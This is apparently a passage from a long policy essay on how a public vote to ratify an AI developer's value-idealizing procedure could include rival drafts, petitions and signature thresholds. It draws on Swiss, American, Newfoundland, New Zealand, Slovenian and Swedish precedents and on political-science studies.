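The signature threshold can differ between petition committees. Uruguay sets the same one for every petition, and in 1958 two rival constitutional reforms each needed signatures from a tenth of the electorate. The political scientist George Tsebelis would lower the threshold for later proposals, Wagenaar reports, to give the first proposer a reason to offer something popular. The case for a low threshold for rival proposals is stronger in a ratification vote, where the drafter needs no signatures.

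### Why an unused petition can restrain the drafter

Gerber (1993), in *Are Legislators Afraid of Initiatives?*, modelled legislators who know that someone may answer their law with an initiative. They can avoid defeat by passing a law that their opponents don't dislike enough to fight. How far the threat of an initiative restrains them depends largely on what a petition costs. Hug, summarising this research, notes that if anyone could propose an alternative for free, the outcome would be the median voter's ideal policy.

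In the running example, suppose that the people who would petition for M have their ideal at 4, and that they dislike the effort of petitioning as much as an outcome one point further away. If the drafter proposes 7, a petition for M brings the outcome three points closer to their ideal, which outweighs the effort, so they petition and M beats S. If the drafter proposes 5, a petition would bring the outcome only one point closer, which just offsets the effort, so they don't petition, and 5 beats the default by 76 to 24. A drafter who foresees this proposes 5.

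| Cost of petitioning for M | Drafter's best proposal | Drafter's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 4 | 0 |
| 1 point | 5 | 1 |
| 2 points | 6 | 2 |
| 3 points or more | 7 | 3 |

The drafter's gain is the cost of a petition or the distance between the default and the median voter's ideal, whichever is smaller. The right to petition therefore changes nothing if a petition costs three points or more. If the default were at 3 instead, the right would reduce the gain only if a petition cost less than one point.

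It also matters who is able to petition. Suppose the only organised group has its ideal at 3 and would lose one point by petitioning. It could respond to a proposal of 5 by nominating an option just above 3, which the median voter would narrowly prefer, and gain almost two points. The drafter would have to stop at 4.5 to prevent a petition. But if only the 37 voters at 7 were organised, nobody would petition against S.

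When self-interested representatives are unsure what voters want, initiatives can lead them to choose policies further from what the voter wants, according to an abstract in *Direct Democracy and Political Economy*, which collects research by the economist John Matsusaka. They may give in to an extreme group to prevent a petition. For example, a drafter who would have been content with M might move to 6 because wealthy admirers of full extrapolation were threatening to nominate S.

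Petitions also protect large majorities better than small ones. In the model in *The Democratic Effect of Direct Democracy* (Leemann and Wasserfallen, 2016), voters weigh how much they dislike a law against the cost of fighting it. If that cost is 0.35 on a scale where full support for the law is 1, they fight only when support is below 32.5 percent, so a law with 40 percent support survives even though most voters oppose it.

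### Whether legislators really respond

Gerber tested her argument on American state laws requiring parental consent for teenagers' abortions. *Legislative Response to the Threat of Popular Initiatives* (1996) found that legislatures in states with initiatives passed laws closer to what the median voter wanted than legislatures in other states did. The study covers only one issue, and it doesn't separate the effect of the threat of an initiative from other differences between the states.

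*Disentangling the Direct and Indirect Effects of the Initiative Process* (Matsusaka, 2012) compared policy with majority opinion on nine issues in all 50 states.

| Situation in the state | Share of policies matching majority opinion |
|---|---|
| No right of initiative | 46.9% |
| Right exists, but voters approved no initiative on the issue | 56.1% |
| Voters approved an initiative on the issue | 78.0% |

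After adjusting for public opinion, income and other factors, Matsusaka estimated that the threat alone raised the chance of a match by 9 percentage points. Where voters had approved an initiative, the chance was 35 points higher than in states that don't allow initiatives.

Much of the evidence for that larger effect comes from term limits, which restrict how long politicians may hold office. They were on the ballot in 21 states, and the extra effect of approved initiatives is no longer statistically significant when they are excluded. This is less of a weakness for a ratification vote, because legislators have a personal reason to resist the majority on term limits, much as a developer has a reason to resist limits on its own control of an AI.

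Swiss evidence suggests that petitions influence policy through the threat of a vote. Leemann and Wasserfallen surveyed 1,507 voters and 431 politicians about ten policies that cantons can choose whether to adopt. Where the government and the voters disagreed, policy matched the majority of voters more often in cantons that made petitions easy. Where they agreed, the ease of petitioning had no effect. Having held a vote on the issue in the previous three years made no difference either, which suggests that politicians had adjusted in advance. Leemann (2016), in *Is direct democracy effective?*, compares this to speeding tickets, which deter drivers even when the police issue none.

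The two bodies of evidence also conflict on whether the difficulty of petitioning matters. Matsusaka found no reliable link between a state's signature requirement and how well its policies matched opinion, while the Swiss results depend on how hard it is to petition. But the Swiss measure includes the time allowed for collecting signatures as well as the number required, and the cantons are otherwise more alike than American states.

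The threat may also be weaker than the theory implies. Robinson (2021) points out that initiatives regularly pass, which they would never need to do if legislators always gave way in time. Some researchers have found that initiatives don't make policy more responsive to opinion. They compared how sharply policy changes as public support rises in states with and without initiatives. Matsusaka has shown that this comparison is invalid, because a state can respond strongly to changes in opinion and still choose what the majority opposes.

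A company drafting a procedure for idealizing values is probably further from the public than an elected government is, and the Swiss results suggest that a right to petition helps most in that situation. But legislators face petitions year after year and want to be re-elected, while the company may face a single vote and might gamble that nobody will manage to petition in time. Organisers should therefore set a threshold that several groups can reach, rather than rely on the threat of a petition.

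An option that wins the vote may still not be carried out faithfully. Gerber, Lupia and McCubbins (2004), in *When Does Government Limit the Impact of Voter Initiatives?*, note that officials ignore or substantially alter many successful initiatives, often because the people who must carry them out had opposed them. If voters chose M, a developer that had campaigned for S would be in the same position, so someone else would need the power to inspect its work.

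### Newfoundland, 1948

In 1934 Britain replaced Newfoundland's elected government with an appointed Commission of Government. After the Second World War, a National Convention of 45 elected members had to recommend what should replace it. The members all agreed that a referendum should offer two options: a return to self-government, called responsible government, and the continuation of the Commission. Joseph Smallwood, a member who favoured confederation with Canada, moved to add it as a third option, but the convention rejected the motion by 29 votes to 16 in January 1948 (Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador, *The Newfoundland National Convention, 1946-1948*).

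Smallwood's side then appealed to the public by radio and door to door. According to the Hub, they collected about 60,000 names, and London agreed to add the option after seeing them. In March, Britain announced that confederation would be on the ballot.

| Option | First vote, 3 June | Second vote, 22 July |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible government | 69,400 (44.6%) | 71,334 (47.7%) |
| Confederation with Canada | 64,066 (41.1%) | 78,323 (52.3%) |
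| Commission of Government | 22,311 (14.3%) | Not on the ballot |

The figures come from Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *The 1948 Referendums*. If the ballot had offered only the convention's options, responsible government would very probably have won. The Commission would have needed the votes of about 87 percent of the people who chose confederation in June to beat it. The convention had therefore left out an option that a majority preferred to the likely winner, even though voters had elected the convention.

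It is less clear that the petition put confederation on the ballot. The historian Fitzgerald writes that Britain had decided to add it before Smallwood's side delivered its telegrams. Britain had also reserved the final decision about the ballot, according to *Negotiating Final Terms of Union with Canada*. It had told a delegation from the convention that a self-governing Newfoundland could expect no financial help. Fitzgerald's account fits these facts better than The Hub's. Newfoundland shows that an added option can win, but it is weak evidence that petitioners can overrule a drafter who wants to keep their option off the ballot.

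Smallwood also had the Canadian government's help with the text. He and his allies spent the summer of 1947 in Ottawa negotiating draft terms of union. The talks postponed the referendum and gave them a detailed proposal to campaign for. Voters could follow the argument because the radio carried the convention's debates, and Active History's *Newfoundland's 1948 Referendum* (2018) rejects the charge that voters did not know what they were voting on. A committee nominating a procedure for idealizing values would need a partner with comparable expertise, and the obvious candidates are other AI companies and governments.

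### New Zealand's fifth flag

In 2015 New Zealand's government asked the public to design a new national flag. Anyone could submit an entry without collecting signatures, and people sent in 10,292. An appointed panel cut these to four. Three showed a silver fern, including two that differed only in colour, and critics complained that the choice was narrow and close to the taste of the prime minister, John Key.

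A petition of about 50,000 signatures, roughly 1.6 percent of registered voters, asked for a fifth design called Red Peak. The petition had no legal force, but parliament gave way and added it. When voters ranked the five flags, Red Peak came third, with about 9 percent of first preferences. One of the fern designs won that vote, then lost to the existing flag in March 2016 by about 57 percent to 43.

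So the petition added an option without changing the result. It still achieved something, because voters got to reject an option that the panel had kept from them. But this petition was unusually easy to organise. People could judge the design at a glance and share it online, and parliament gave up little by adding a flag. A company would have far more reason to refuse a rival procedure, so a ratification vote needs a legal right to nominate options.

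### Bern's energy law, and why other Swiss voters refused the right

Bern gives its voters such a right. In March 2010 the cantonal parliament passed an energy law with compulsory energy labels for housing and a levy on electricity. With support from local businesses and homeowners' associations, the Swiss People's Party wrote a counter-draft that changed the provisions on labels and the levy and paid for renewable energy from general cantonal funds. The petition for the counter-draft collected more than twice the required number of signatures. In the 2011 vote, 79 percent approved the counter-draft and 32 percent approved parliament's version.

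Voters could approve both, and at least 11 percent did, since the two figures add up to 111. If the ballot had offered only parliament's law, some of the counter-draft's supporters might have accepted it as better than nothing, raising its support above 32 percent. Even so, an option from outside parliament easily beat the official one, and voters who disliked the official law did not have to keep the old one. Of the three cases, this is the closest to what a ratification vote needs, because the petitioners had a legal right to answer a complete text with one of their own, and they did so.

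The winners in Bern were hardly outsiders, however. About half of the canton's petitioned counter-drafts have come from opposition parties, which already have lawyers, members and money. The homeowners' associations had a direct interest in weaker duties for homeowners. A large majority still agreed with them, but a less organised group might have struggled to get its own version to the ballot.

Centre-left parties tried to extend the right to national laws with an initiative they launched in 1995. They were reacting to a pension reform that many people voted against because it raised women's retirement age from 62 to 64. Under their plan, 50,000 signatures would have put a counter-draft beside a law passed by parliament. Geiser reports in *Initiative calls for more choice for voters* that the government, parliament and three of the four governing parties opposed it. They argued that ballots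 would become hard to understand and balanced compromises harder to reach. About two-thirds of voters rejected the plan in September 2000.

A pension reform may be a compromise that pays for popular benefits with an unpopular rise in the retirement age, and petitioners can offer the benefits without the rise. Similarly, a committee could copy the drafter's procedure but leave out a tedious safety check or a delay before the AI acts. Such a counter-draft might be popular because its dangers are hard to see. The eligibility test can catch some of these omissions if the checkers ask what the missing part was for.

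Zurich adopted the constructive referendum in its 2006 constitution, and its voters abolished it in 2012. By then petitioners in the canton had put more than one counter-draft on the same ballot, the kind of complication that opponents of the national plan had predicted. Bern has kept the right, and its experience suggests that voters can handle one counter-draft, but it is weaker evidence of what happens with five. A second petition for something close to M could also restore the drafter's victory under some counting rules.

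### How many signatures to require

A percentage that looks small may be a very large number of people. The electorates below are rounded.

| Electorate | 0.1 percent | 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million (about New Zealand) | 3,500 | 35,000 |
| 50 million (about the United Kingdom) | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| 250 million (about the United States) | 250,000 | 2.5 million |
| 1 billion (about India) | 1 million | 10 million |
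| 6 billion (roughly all adults) | 6 million | 60 million |

Switzerland requires 50,000 signatures to challenge a law and 100,000 to propose a constitutional amendment, or about 0.9 and 1.8 percent of its 5.6 million voters. Those petitions are usually about matters that a collector can explain in a conversation on the street. A collector who had to explain how an AI should combine the extrapolated wishes of millions of people would get fewer signatures per hour.

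A committee also needs experts and a following. A university laboratory could probably write a complete procedure but would struggle to find 250,000 supporters. A trade union or a church could find the supporters but would need outside engineers. At 0.1 percent of a national electorate, partnerships between such groups seem feasible, as do nominations by parties and large charities. At 1 percent, probably only major parties, the largest membership organisations and sponsors who can pay could make nominations in a big country. The higher threshold would mostly select for organisation and wealth, which have little to do with whether a procedure could win.

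In a worldwide vote, even 0.1 percent would be too high. Few organizations could collect six million signatures for a technical document, apart from governments, the largest religions and companies with a billion users. The drafter might be one of those companies. A threshold of 0.01 percent, or 600,000 signatures, would be more realistic. A fixed number, by contrast, is harder to reach in a small electorate. The 100,000 signatures in Frazier's proposal would be 0.04 percent of the American electorate but nearly 3 percent of New Zealand's.

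Organisers of a worldwide vote might also require support from several countries, so that one populous country can't fill the ballot alone. They should not require it from every country, because a single country with too few signatures could then block a petition. Ohio's legislature proposed a rule in 2023 that would have given each county this power, by making petitions for constitutional amendments meet a 5 percent signature requirement in all 88 counties instead of 44.

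A low signature threshold will produce more nominations than a ballot can hold, but openly shortening a long list is easier than discovering which options a high threshold excluded.

### Money and organised interests

Petitioners often pay people to collect signatures. Wagenaar reports that wealthy individuals and organisations have spent as much as $2 million to qualify an initiative in California. At the time, the state required about 366,000 valid signatures for an ordinary law and 585,000 for a constitutional amendment. Including lawyers' fees, $2 million comes to between $3.40 and $5.50 per required signature. Some later campaigns have paid more than $10.

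At $5 to $10 per signature, collecting signatures from 0.1 percent of the American electorate would cost $1.25 million to $2.5 million, and 1 percent would cost ten times as much. Writing and testing the text would add to the cost. A large AI company could easily pay either sum, but a volunteer group could not afford the higher one. In the running example, the same threshold might mean a loss of a fraction of a point for a company and more than three points for a volunteer group.

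Business groups spend far more than anyone else on American ballot measures, but Matsusaka's *Direct Democracy and Political Economy* gives several kinds of evidence that they don't buy favourable laws this way. Between 1904 and 2021, more state initiatives went against business interests than favoured them, both among those on the ballot and among those that passed. In California, business groups more often paid to oppose initiatives than to support them. The share prices of corporate contributors tended to rise when initiatives failed and fall when they passed. Business did better with measures that legislatures had put on the ballot, and the results for trade unions were similar.

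There are exceptions. In 2009 Ohio voters approved an initiative from gambling companies that authorised casinos on specific land the sponsors controlled. In 2015 they rejected one that would have legalised marijuana and given its sponsors exclusive rights to run the ten permitted growing sites. In both cases voters could find out who would profit. In a procedure for idealizing values, a technical choice, such as which records the AI uses to infer people's wishes, might benefit a company that holds those records without most voters noticing. Matsusaka's evidence is therefore reassuring about money's power to win votes on familiar subjects, but less so about hidden advantages in a technical text. Reviewers should ask who would gain commercially from each nomination and print the answer beside the list of funders.

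### Keeping the petition rules out of the drafter's hands

Legislatures often try to make petitioning harder. Matsusaka (2025), in *Direct Democracy Backsliding, 1955–2024*, counted 78 constitutional amendments that American state legislatures proposed to restrict initiatives and referendums, and 17 to make them easier. The most common restriction, with 28 proposals, was to require more signatures or a wider geographic spread of them. Another 16 proposals gave petitioners less time. Voters approved 56 percent of the restrictions, so 44 took effect.

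Ohio's 2023 proposal would also have raised the majority required to pass amendments from 50 to 60 percent and abolished the ten-day period for replacing invalid signatures. Voters rejected the proposal, which the legislature had put to a vote three months before an abortion rights initiative that its leaders opposed. That year, Democrats in California introduced a bill to halve the signature collection period for initiatives to 90 days, after industry had sponsored several initiatives and referendums. The bill passed only after its main provisions were removed.

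Matsusaka found little statistical evidence that legislatures generally restrict petitions to win particular fights, but the Ohio and California cases show how easily someone could. In a ratification vote, organisers should fix the threshold, the collection period and the verification rules before the drafter publishes a proposal. They should also let committees replace invalid signatures, because otherwise a committee could lose its place on the ballot through clerical errors.

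### Forged signatures and invented people

Paying collectors per signature gives them a reason to forge signatures. In Michigan in 2022, election officials found that 36 collectors had submitted at least 68,000 invalid signatures on candidates' petitions, and five candidates for governor lost their places on the ballot. Paying collectors by the hour would weaken the incentive. California's bill was a more modest attempt to weaken it, and would have required volunteers to gather at least 10 percent of the signatures on petitions to overturn a law.

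Where there is an electoral register, officials can check a random sample of signatures against it. A sample of 1,000 can estimate the share of invalid signatures to within about three percentage points. But sampling often misses people who signed twice. If officials check one signature in 20, the chance that both of a person's signatures are in the sample is only one in 400. With 250,000 signatures, comparing all the names by computer is a better way to find duplicates.

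Software can also invent supporters or use real people's names without their knowledge. After American regulators invited comments on internet rules in 2017, the New York attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. One college student submitted more than seven million of them. Language models make this kind of fraud harder to spot because they can write every message differently. Organisers should therefore ignore how many comments or emails a nomination receives and count only signatures they can tie to a person.

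Verifying petition signatures is difficult in a worldwide vote because no register of the world's adults exists. Organisers would need some proof of personhood, a way to show that each signature comes from a different living person, and each method has drawbacks.

| Method | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Government identity documents | Officials already know how to check them | Hundreds of millions of people have none, and a government could issue false ones |
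| Biometric scans, such as iris scans | They can detect a second registration by the same person | People have to trust whoever holds or processes the scans |
| Signing in person | It is hard to automate | It is expensive and excludes people in remote places |
| Vouching by people already verified | It needs no documents | Groups can vouch for invented members |

Accepting more than one method would include more people, but someone could sign once with each unless the systems could detect the overlap. Some double signing is tolerable for a nomination, because the petition only gets an option onto the ballot, but the vote itself would need stricter checks.

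The drafter should not run the system. It could learn from the signatures who opposes its proposal, and it could delay or reject the registrations of people likely to sign. This is a practical concern because Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also co-founded World, a project that verifies people by scanning their irises. If OpenAI were the drafter, World could not be a neutral judge of who counts as a person.

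Proof of personhood also can't show that the signer understood the text or signed freely. A company could offer a free month of its AI service for a signature, or have its AI recommend one petition to millions of real users. Organisers could ban payment for signing and require companies to disclose any promotion by their products, but they would need access to the companies' records to enforce either rule.

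## Commissioning rival drafts

Petitions let outsiders answer the drafter, but only if they can pay for experts and signature collectors. Organisers could instead commission two or more bodies to write complete procedures and put every draft on the ballot beside the default. This would add the competition missing from Romer and Rosenthal's model of a single drafter. Whether it reduces the drafter's gain depends on what the drafting bodies want and how voters compare their drafts.

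### When competition moves drafts toward the median voter

Suppose the organisers of the running example commission one body whose ideal is 9 and another whose ideal is 0, and the count compares every pair of options. If the body at 9 proposes 7, as it would if it had no rival, the other body can win with a procedure at 2, because the median voter, at 4, is two points from 2 and three from 7. The body at 9 would come down to 5.9 rather than end up with 2. Its rival would then have to offer something like 2.2. Each reply must be a little closer to 4 than the one before, and the bodies stop only when both are at 4.

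If the bodies' ideals are 9 and 8 instead, both propose 7, because both prefer it to anything lower and voters would choose the default over anything higher. The gain therefore stays at 3, and adding ten more bodies with similar ideals would not reduce it.

Bodies that agree may still compete if each wants to write the winning text, perhaps for money or prestige. If both propose 7 and have an even chance of winning, either can make sure of winning by proposing 6.9. The other can then propose 6.8, and so on down to 4. But real procedures may not differ by such small amounts. If the only workable ones are S at 7 and M at 4, a body that switches from S to M gives up three points to raise its chance of winning from a half to a certainty, so it will switch only if it values authorship at more than six points.

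Disagreement doesn't help if a rival refuses to compromise. A body at 0 that will propose only 0 loses to the default, which leaves the body at 9 free to win with 7. Even rivals who want to influence the result may stop short of 4 if they are unsure what voters want. Suppose both bodies think the median voter is equally likely to be anywhere between 3 and 5. The body at 9 then does best to propose 5 and the body at 0 to propose 3, because a proposal closer to 4 would win more often but gain its proposer too little when it won. Each body wins half the time, and the result is one point from the middle of the range, whereas 7 is three points away.

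Voters also have to believe that the winner will keep to its text. Competition for votes seems to bring the policies of US House candidates only slightly closer together, because the candidates can't credibly commit to a compromise. A written procedure is more binding than a campaign promise, but a developer could still move back toward 9 when filling gaps in the text, so another body should settle disputes about what it means.

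### Asking one drafter for two options

Letting the existing drafter offer a second option would be cheaper. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2014), in *Some Simple Tests of Rational Voting and Agenda Setting*, studied Oregon school districts between 1980 and 1983, when the state abruptly changed its rules for budget elections. They tested the predictions that officials who may put either one or two budgets to voters will put only one, and that when two budgets are on the same ballot, the second will meet more opposition.

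The running example shows why a drafter would decline the offer. If the count compares options in pairs, adding M to a ballot with S and D would only give the majority a way to avoid S. A procedure at 8 would lose to D, so adding it would achieve nothing. On this reasoning, organisers who merely allow a second option should not expect to get one.

More options can help the drafter under a different counting rule, though. Suppose each voter marks one option and the option with the most marks wins. The drafter lists D, L, M and a procedure at 9. D gets 24 votes, L gets 21 and M gets 18. The 37 voters at 7 choose the procedure at 9 because it is nearest to them, and it wins. Against D alone, it would have lost by 63 to 37. The drafter gains 5, compared with 3 when S was the only alternative to the default. So a lone drafter who offers several moderate options may be trying to divide the moderate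 vote.

### How the Swiss parliament answers initiatives

Switzerland has long put rival drafts to voters. When petitioners propose a constitutional amendment in specific terms, the Federal Assembly (the national parliament) may put its own version, called a direct counter-draft, to voters on the same day. Voters can approve both and say which they prefer if both pass.

Parliament rarely uses this power. Between 1958 and 2018, national ballots paired an initiative with a counter-draft only twelve times. According to the political scientist Georg Lutz, quoted in International IDEA's *Which institutions can propose an alternative*, parliament usually writes a counter-draft when it thinks an initiative is too radical but accepts that the issue matters. Counter-drafts tend to fall between the initiative and existing law. Until 1987 voters could support only one of the two texts, and sponsors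 often withdrew their initiative to improve the counter-draft's chances.

Swiss initiatives usually fail. Le News' *Swiss votes initiatives and referenda a guide* (2025) counts 236 votes on initiatives, and 11 percent succeeded. In March 2026 voters considered an initiative to protect the supply of cash and a government counter-draft with the same aim. Bloomberg's *Swiss Put Cash Into Constitution to Guard Against Its Demise* (2026) reports 45.6 percent support for the initiative. The counter-draft won 73.4 percent, and gfs.bern's *Mobilising support for the SRG initiative and individual taxation* attributes this support to its more pragmatic and proportionate design. Most voters therefore preferred the counter-draft to the existing constitution, and the existing constitution to the initiative. A yes-or-no vote on the initiative alone would probably have left them with less than they wanted.

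Counter-drafts don't always win. The solar energy initiative of the 1990s proposed a levy on non-renewable energy, with at least half of the proceeds going to solar power. Parliament's version kept a levy but would have spent the money on renewable energy more generally. Voters rejected both in 2000. Comparing the success rates of counter-drafts and initiatives would be misleading, since parliament chooses which initiatives to answer.

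A text between the initiative and the existing law may still be far from the median voter. Suppose petitioners propose S at 7, and parliament, which likes the default, replies with a counter-draft at 1.1. The counter-draft beats S by 63 to 37 and D by 76 to 24, although it changes almost nothing. Parliament can do this because it writes last. Swiss law requires a valid initiative to go to voters as it stands, so the sponsors can't improve their text after seeing the counter-draft.

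Sponsors who expected such a reply would do better to propose 4 from the start, but they may misjudge the public or care more about making a point. Organisers of a ratification vote could prevent the problem by having each drafting body publish an outline, allowing time for all of them to react, and collecting the final texts on the same day.

Parliament can also reply with an indirect counter-proposal, which is an ordinary law. Swissinfo's *How Swiss direct democracy works* explains that this law goes ahead if the sponsors keep their initiative on the ballot and voters reject it. An AI company could similarly promise to improve its value document if voters reject a rival procedure. That would change the default mid-campaign, and the company might be able to withdraw the promise later. The company should have to put the improvement on the ballot as its own draft.

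### Slovenia's three electoral systems

In 1996 Slovenians voted on three proposals for electing their parliament. The largest opposition party, the Social Democrats, started the process with a petition for majority voting. In response, deputies from the governing coalition proposed one alternative, and the National Council, the upper chamber, proposed another.

| Draft | Origin | For | Against |
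|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting in 88 districts, with a second round if needed | Petition with 43,710 signatures | 259,687 (44.5%) | 139,384 (23.9%) |
| Proportional representation across the whole country | 30 deputies | 152,784 (26.2%) | 207,965 (35.7%) |
| A mixture of district and party-list seats | National Council | 83,864 (14.4%) | 237,041 (40.6%) |

The percentages are shares of all ballots, including invalid ones. The drafters did not compromise, and the ballot gave them little reason to. Republiška volilna komisija's *Odlok o razpisu zakonodajnega referenduma za volitve v Državni zbor* (1996), the electoral commission's decree on the vote, let voters mark "for" beside only one draft, so a compromise that was everyone's second choice would have won few marks. Marking "for" twice or expressing no view on any draft spoiled a ballot, and almost 10 percent of ballots were invalid.

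The day after the vote, RFE/RL (1996) reported that no draft appeared to have won the necessary majority. But whether one had won depended on which ballots counted. The majority-voting draft had 44.5 percent of all ballots and about 52 percent of those that supported any of the three drafts. If the voters in this second group marked their favourite, a majority of them would have chosen it over either rival in a two-way vote. The special law on determining the result appeared in the official gazette after the original decree calling the referendum, when the rival texts were already public.

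Two years later the Constitutional Court ruled that majority voting had won and that parliament had to legislate for it. Parliament instead wrote proportional representation into the constitution before the 2000 election, as Metina lista's *Majoritarian vs. proportional systems* recounts. A Czech-language study, *Referendum o volebním systému ve Slovinsku v roce 1996*, notes that people often consider the court's decision legal but not legitimate, and most political actors did not accept it.

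Slovenia's experience shows the risk of letting an AI company both write a draft and carry out the result. The petitioners' opponents still controlled the legislature, just as a company that lost to a rival draft would still control its models. Before anyone starts writing, organisers need to decide what counts as a win and who can compel the company to comply.

### Sweden's near-duplicates

Sweden's 1980 referendum on nuclear power offered three options, called lines, each written by a party or an alliance of parties.

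| Option | Supporters | Main proposal | Share of ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | Moderates | Use at most 12 reactors, then phase them out | 18.9% |
| Line 2 | Social Democrats and People's Party | The same, with public ownership of major new power plants | 39.1% |
| Line 3 | Centre Party and Left Party Communists | Stop expansion and close the six working reactors within ten years | 38.7% |

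Lines 1 and 2 had almost identical wording on the front of their ballot papers. Line 2 had further text on the back about energy saving, public ownership and taxing excess profits from hydroelectric power. The Moderates objected mainly to the tax and wrote their own line, Line 1. Together the two lines won 58 percent of the vote, but Line 2 finished fewer than 24,000 votes ahead of Line 3. If slightly more people had chosen Line 1 over Line 2, Line 3 would have come first even though most voters had chosen one of the other two. This danger, in which similar options divide their supporters and let another option win, is called vote splitting.

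The parties had strong reasons to want their own text to win, but they did not produce three distinct choices. No line proposed keeping nuclear power permanently, so voters who wanted that could not vote for it. Competing drafters can agree to leave out an option that none of them wants to defend. AI companies, for example, might all omit a procedure that lets an outside body stop their models. Open nomination would let someone else propose it.

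### New Zealand's extra options

New Zealand's governing National Party had promised a referendum on the electoral system but did not want radical reform. A Royal Commission had already recommended mixed-member proportional representation (MMP), in which a party's share of seats roughly matches its share of votes. National avoided a direct vote between MMP and the existing system. A parliamentary committee proposed a ballot with MMP and two alternatives, including supplementary member, the system the committee preferred. It then added a fourth option, the single transferable vote, because of written submissions from the public.

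In 1992, voters first said whether they wanted change and then which of the four systems they preferred. According to Te Ara's *The 1992 referendum*, 84.7 percent wanted change and 70.5 percent chose MMP, so the extra options failed to divide the reformers, if that was their purpose. Only about 6 percent chose the committee's favourite.

The Royal Commission's work probably helped, because it gave reformers a developed proposal from an independent body to unite behind. The timing of the votes also mattered. According to NZHistory, the government had promised a binding vote in 1993 between the existing system and the most popular alternative. Reformers could therefore disagree in 1992 without handing victory to the existing system. MMP won the 1993 vote by about 54 percent to 46. Supporters of several similar procedures for idealizing values could split much more evenly, particularly if no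 independent body had examined the procedures before the campaign.

### AI companies as rivals

Anthropic and OpenAI are obvious candidates to write drafts, since both already publish documents about how their models should behave. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, wrote most of the company's 2026 constitution. Joe Carlsmith, who argues that no single way of idealizing a person is correct, wrote parts of it, and outside experts and several Claude models gave comments. OpenAI's own employees wrote its Model Spec.

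Anthropic's document explains at length the values and judgment the company hopes Claude will have, and keeps a short list of firm prohibitions. OpenAI's relies more on a chain of command, in which the company's rules outrank instructions from businesses that build on its models, which in turn outrank instructions from users. Anthropic may therefore be more willing to let an AI look beyond what people currently ask for. If so, the two companies could offer voters a real choice about how far to depart from present views.

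The two companies are much closer on who should be in charge. Each has the final say over its own document and would benefit from a procedure that the developer runs. On that question they resemble the bodies at 9 and 8. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and both companies' staff belong to a fairly small professional community.

Commercial rivalry could still make each company want its own draft to win, especially if every developer had to follow the winning text. But a company might value authorship mainly because it expects to interpret the text afterwards. Taking away that power would make the contest fairer, though it might also make the company less willing to compromise to win.

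An effective rival is more likely to come from outside the industry. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* objects to idealized states, which suggests where organisers might look for a body close to 0. Religious organisations, trade unions and governments outside the United States could also disagree with the companies about whose wishes count and who should check the result. They could start from the documents that Anthropic and OpenAI have released for anyone to reuse.

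### Drafts by AI models

AI models could write dozens of drafts in a day, but some evidence suggests that using models from different companies might not guarantee variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers fell into two main groups, a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Similar metaphors don't necessarily imply similar values, but in *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had models choose between pairs of outcomes and found that their preferences grew more alike as the models became more capable.

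Models do differ when values conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang et al., 2025) tested 12 leading models on more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another, and found marked differences between their answers in more than 70,000 cases. The researchers designed the requests to bring out such conflicts, so models probably disagree less often in ordinary use. But anyone writing a procedure for idealizing values has to resolve many conflicts of this kind. Newer models have since replaced those tested in all three studies, so organisers would need to repeat the comparison.

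A standard formula for correlated samples gives a rough idea of what similarity costs. If *n* drafts have positions with an average correlation of *r*, they contain about as much independent information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

unrelated drafts. Ten drafts with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and at 0.8 they are worth about 1.2. These correlations are invented, and nobody has measured the real figure for complete procedures. Organisers could estimate it by having several models write drafts without seeing one another's work, then comparing their answers on whose wishes count, how far to idealize and what is off limits.

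Ten similar drafts at 7 would also restrain a lone drafter less than a single serious rival below 4. It would be better for people with opposing views to choose the positions and use AI to write them up. A union or a church could tell a model what it wanted and check whether the draft matched. Each group should be free to choose its model, because a developer's model might soften proposals that would limit the developer. The group should also show its draft to critics who use another company's model, in case the first model introduced a weakness the group can't see.

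### Choosing and paying the drafting bodies

If the drafter at 9 can pick its own competitor, it will choose someone at 8, or a purist at 0 who would rather lose than compromise. The developer should therefore have no part in choosing the rival drafters. An independent commission could invite applications and ask each body how its procedure would differ from the default, what it would accept as second best and who has funded it. The commission could then choose bodies on opposite sides of the middle of public opinion, which it could estimate from surveys. On issues that don't fit one scale, such as whose wishes count, it would need to look for opposing views on each issue separately.

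The commission would become a target in turn, because anyone who could fill it with friends would control the choice of drafters. Letting different groups appoint one drafting body each would spread the risk. The developer could name one, its organised critics another, and a university or national academy a third. Petitioners should still be able to add a draft in case all three bodies leave out something popular.

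Developers could pay for the work through a levy, if an independent fund distributes the money equally and never withholds it because of a draft's content. A prize for the winning text would encourage bodies with similar ideals to compete, but it would also tempt them to drop safeguards that voters find tedious, so the eligibility test would have to be strict. Members of the drafting bodies should not work for a developer during the process or for a few years afterwards, because a well-paid job could otherwise reward a rival for staying at 7.

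### Access to models, money and time

A drafting body can't show that its procedure works without testing it on the AI that would carry it out. If only the developer's team has access to an unreleased model, only its draft will include test results, and the checkers may reject the others as unproven. Every drafting body should therefore have the same access to models, technical documents and computing power as the developer's own drafters. Engineers could answer questions in writing and send each answer to all the bodies.

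The bodies need their tests of the models to be private, since a developer that could read its rivals' test runs would learn what they were going to propose. A separate organisation could host the models or control the records of the tests. The bodies probably don't need copies of the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and handing them out would make theft easier.

The following budget is a rough estimate for one body with 12 staff working for nine months. It assumes each person costs $250,000 a year, including overheads.

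| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Staff | $2.25 million |
| AI use and trials with members of the public | $750,000 |
| Legal work, translation and plain-language summaries | $500,000 |
| Total | $3.5 million |

Three bodies would cost $10.5 million, or 21 cents per voter in an electorate of 50 million. Higher salaries or large trials could easily double that.

Working in parallel shortens the delay. Swiss law gives the government a year to respond to an initiative and 18 months if it also prepares a counter-draft, so writing a serious alternative can add six months. For a ratification vote, the bodies might publish outlines after three months and finish their texts six months later. If petitioners waited for the finished texts before starting their own 13 months, the process would take 22 months. Starting from the outlines would cut that to 16 months, but the petitioners would risk responding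 to proposals that later changed.

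## Having a citizens' assembly write or choose the menu

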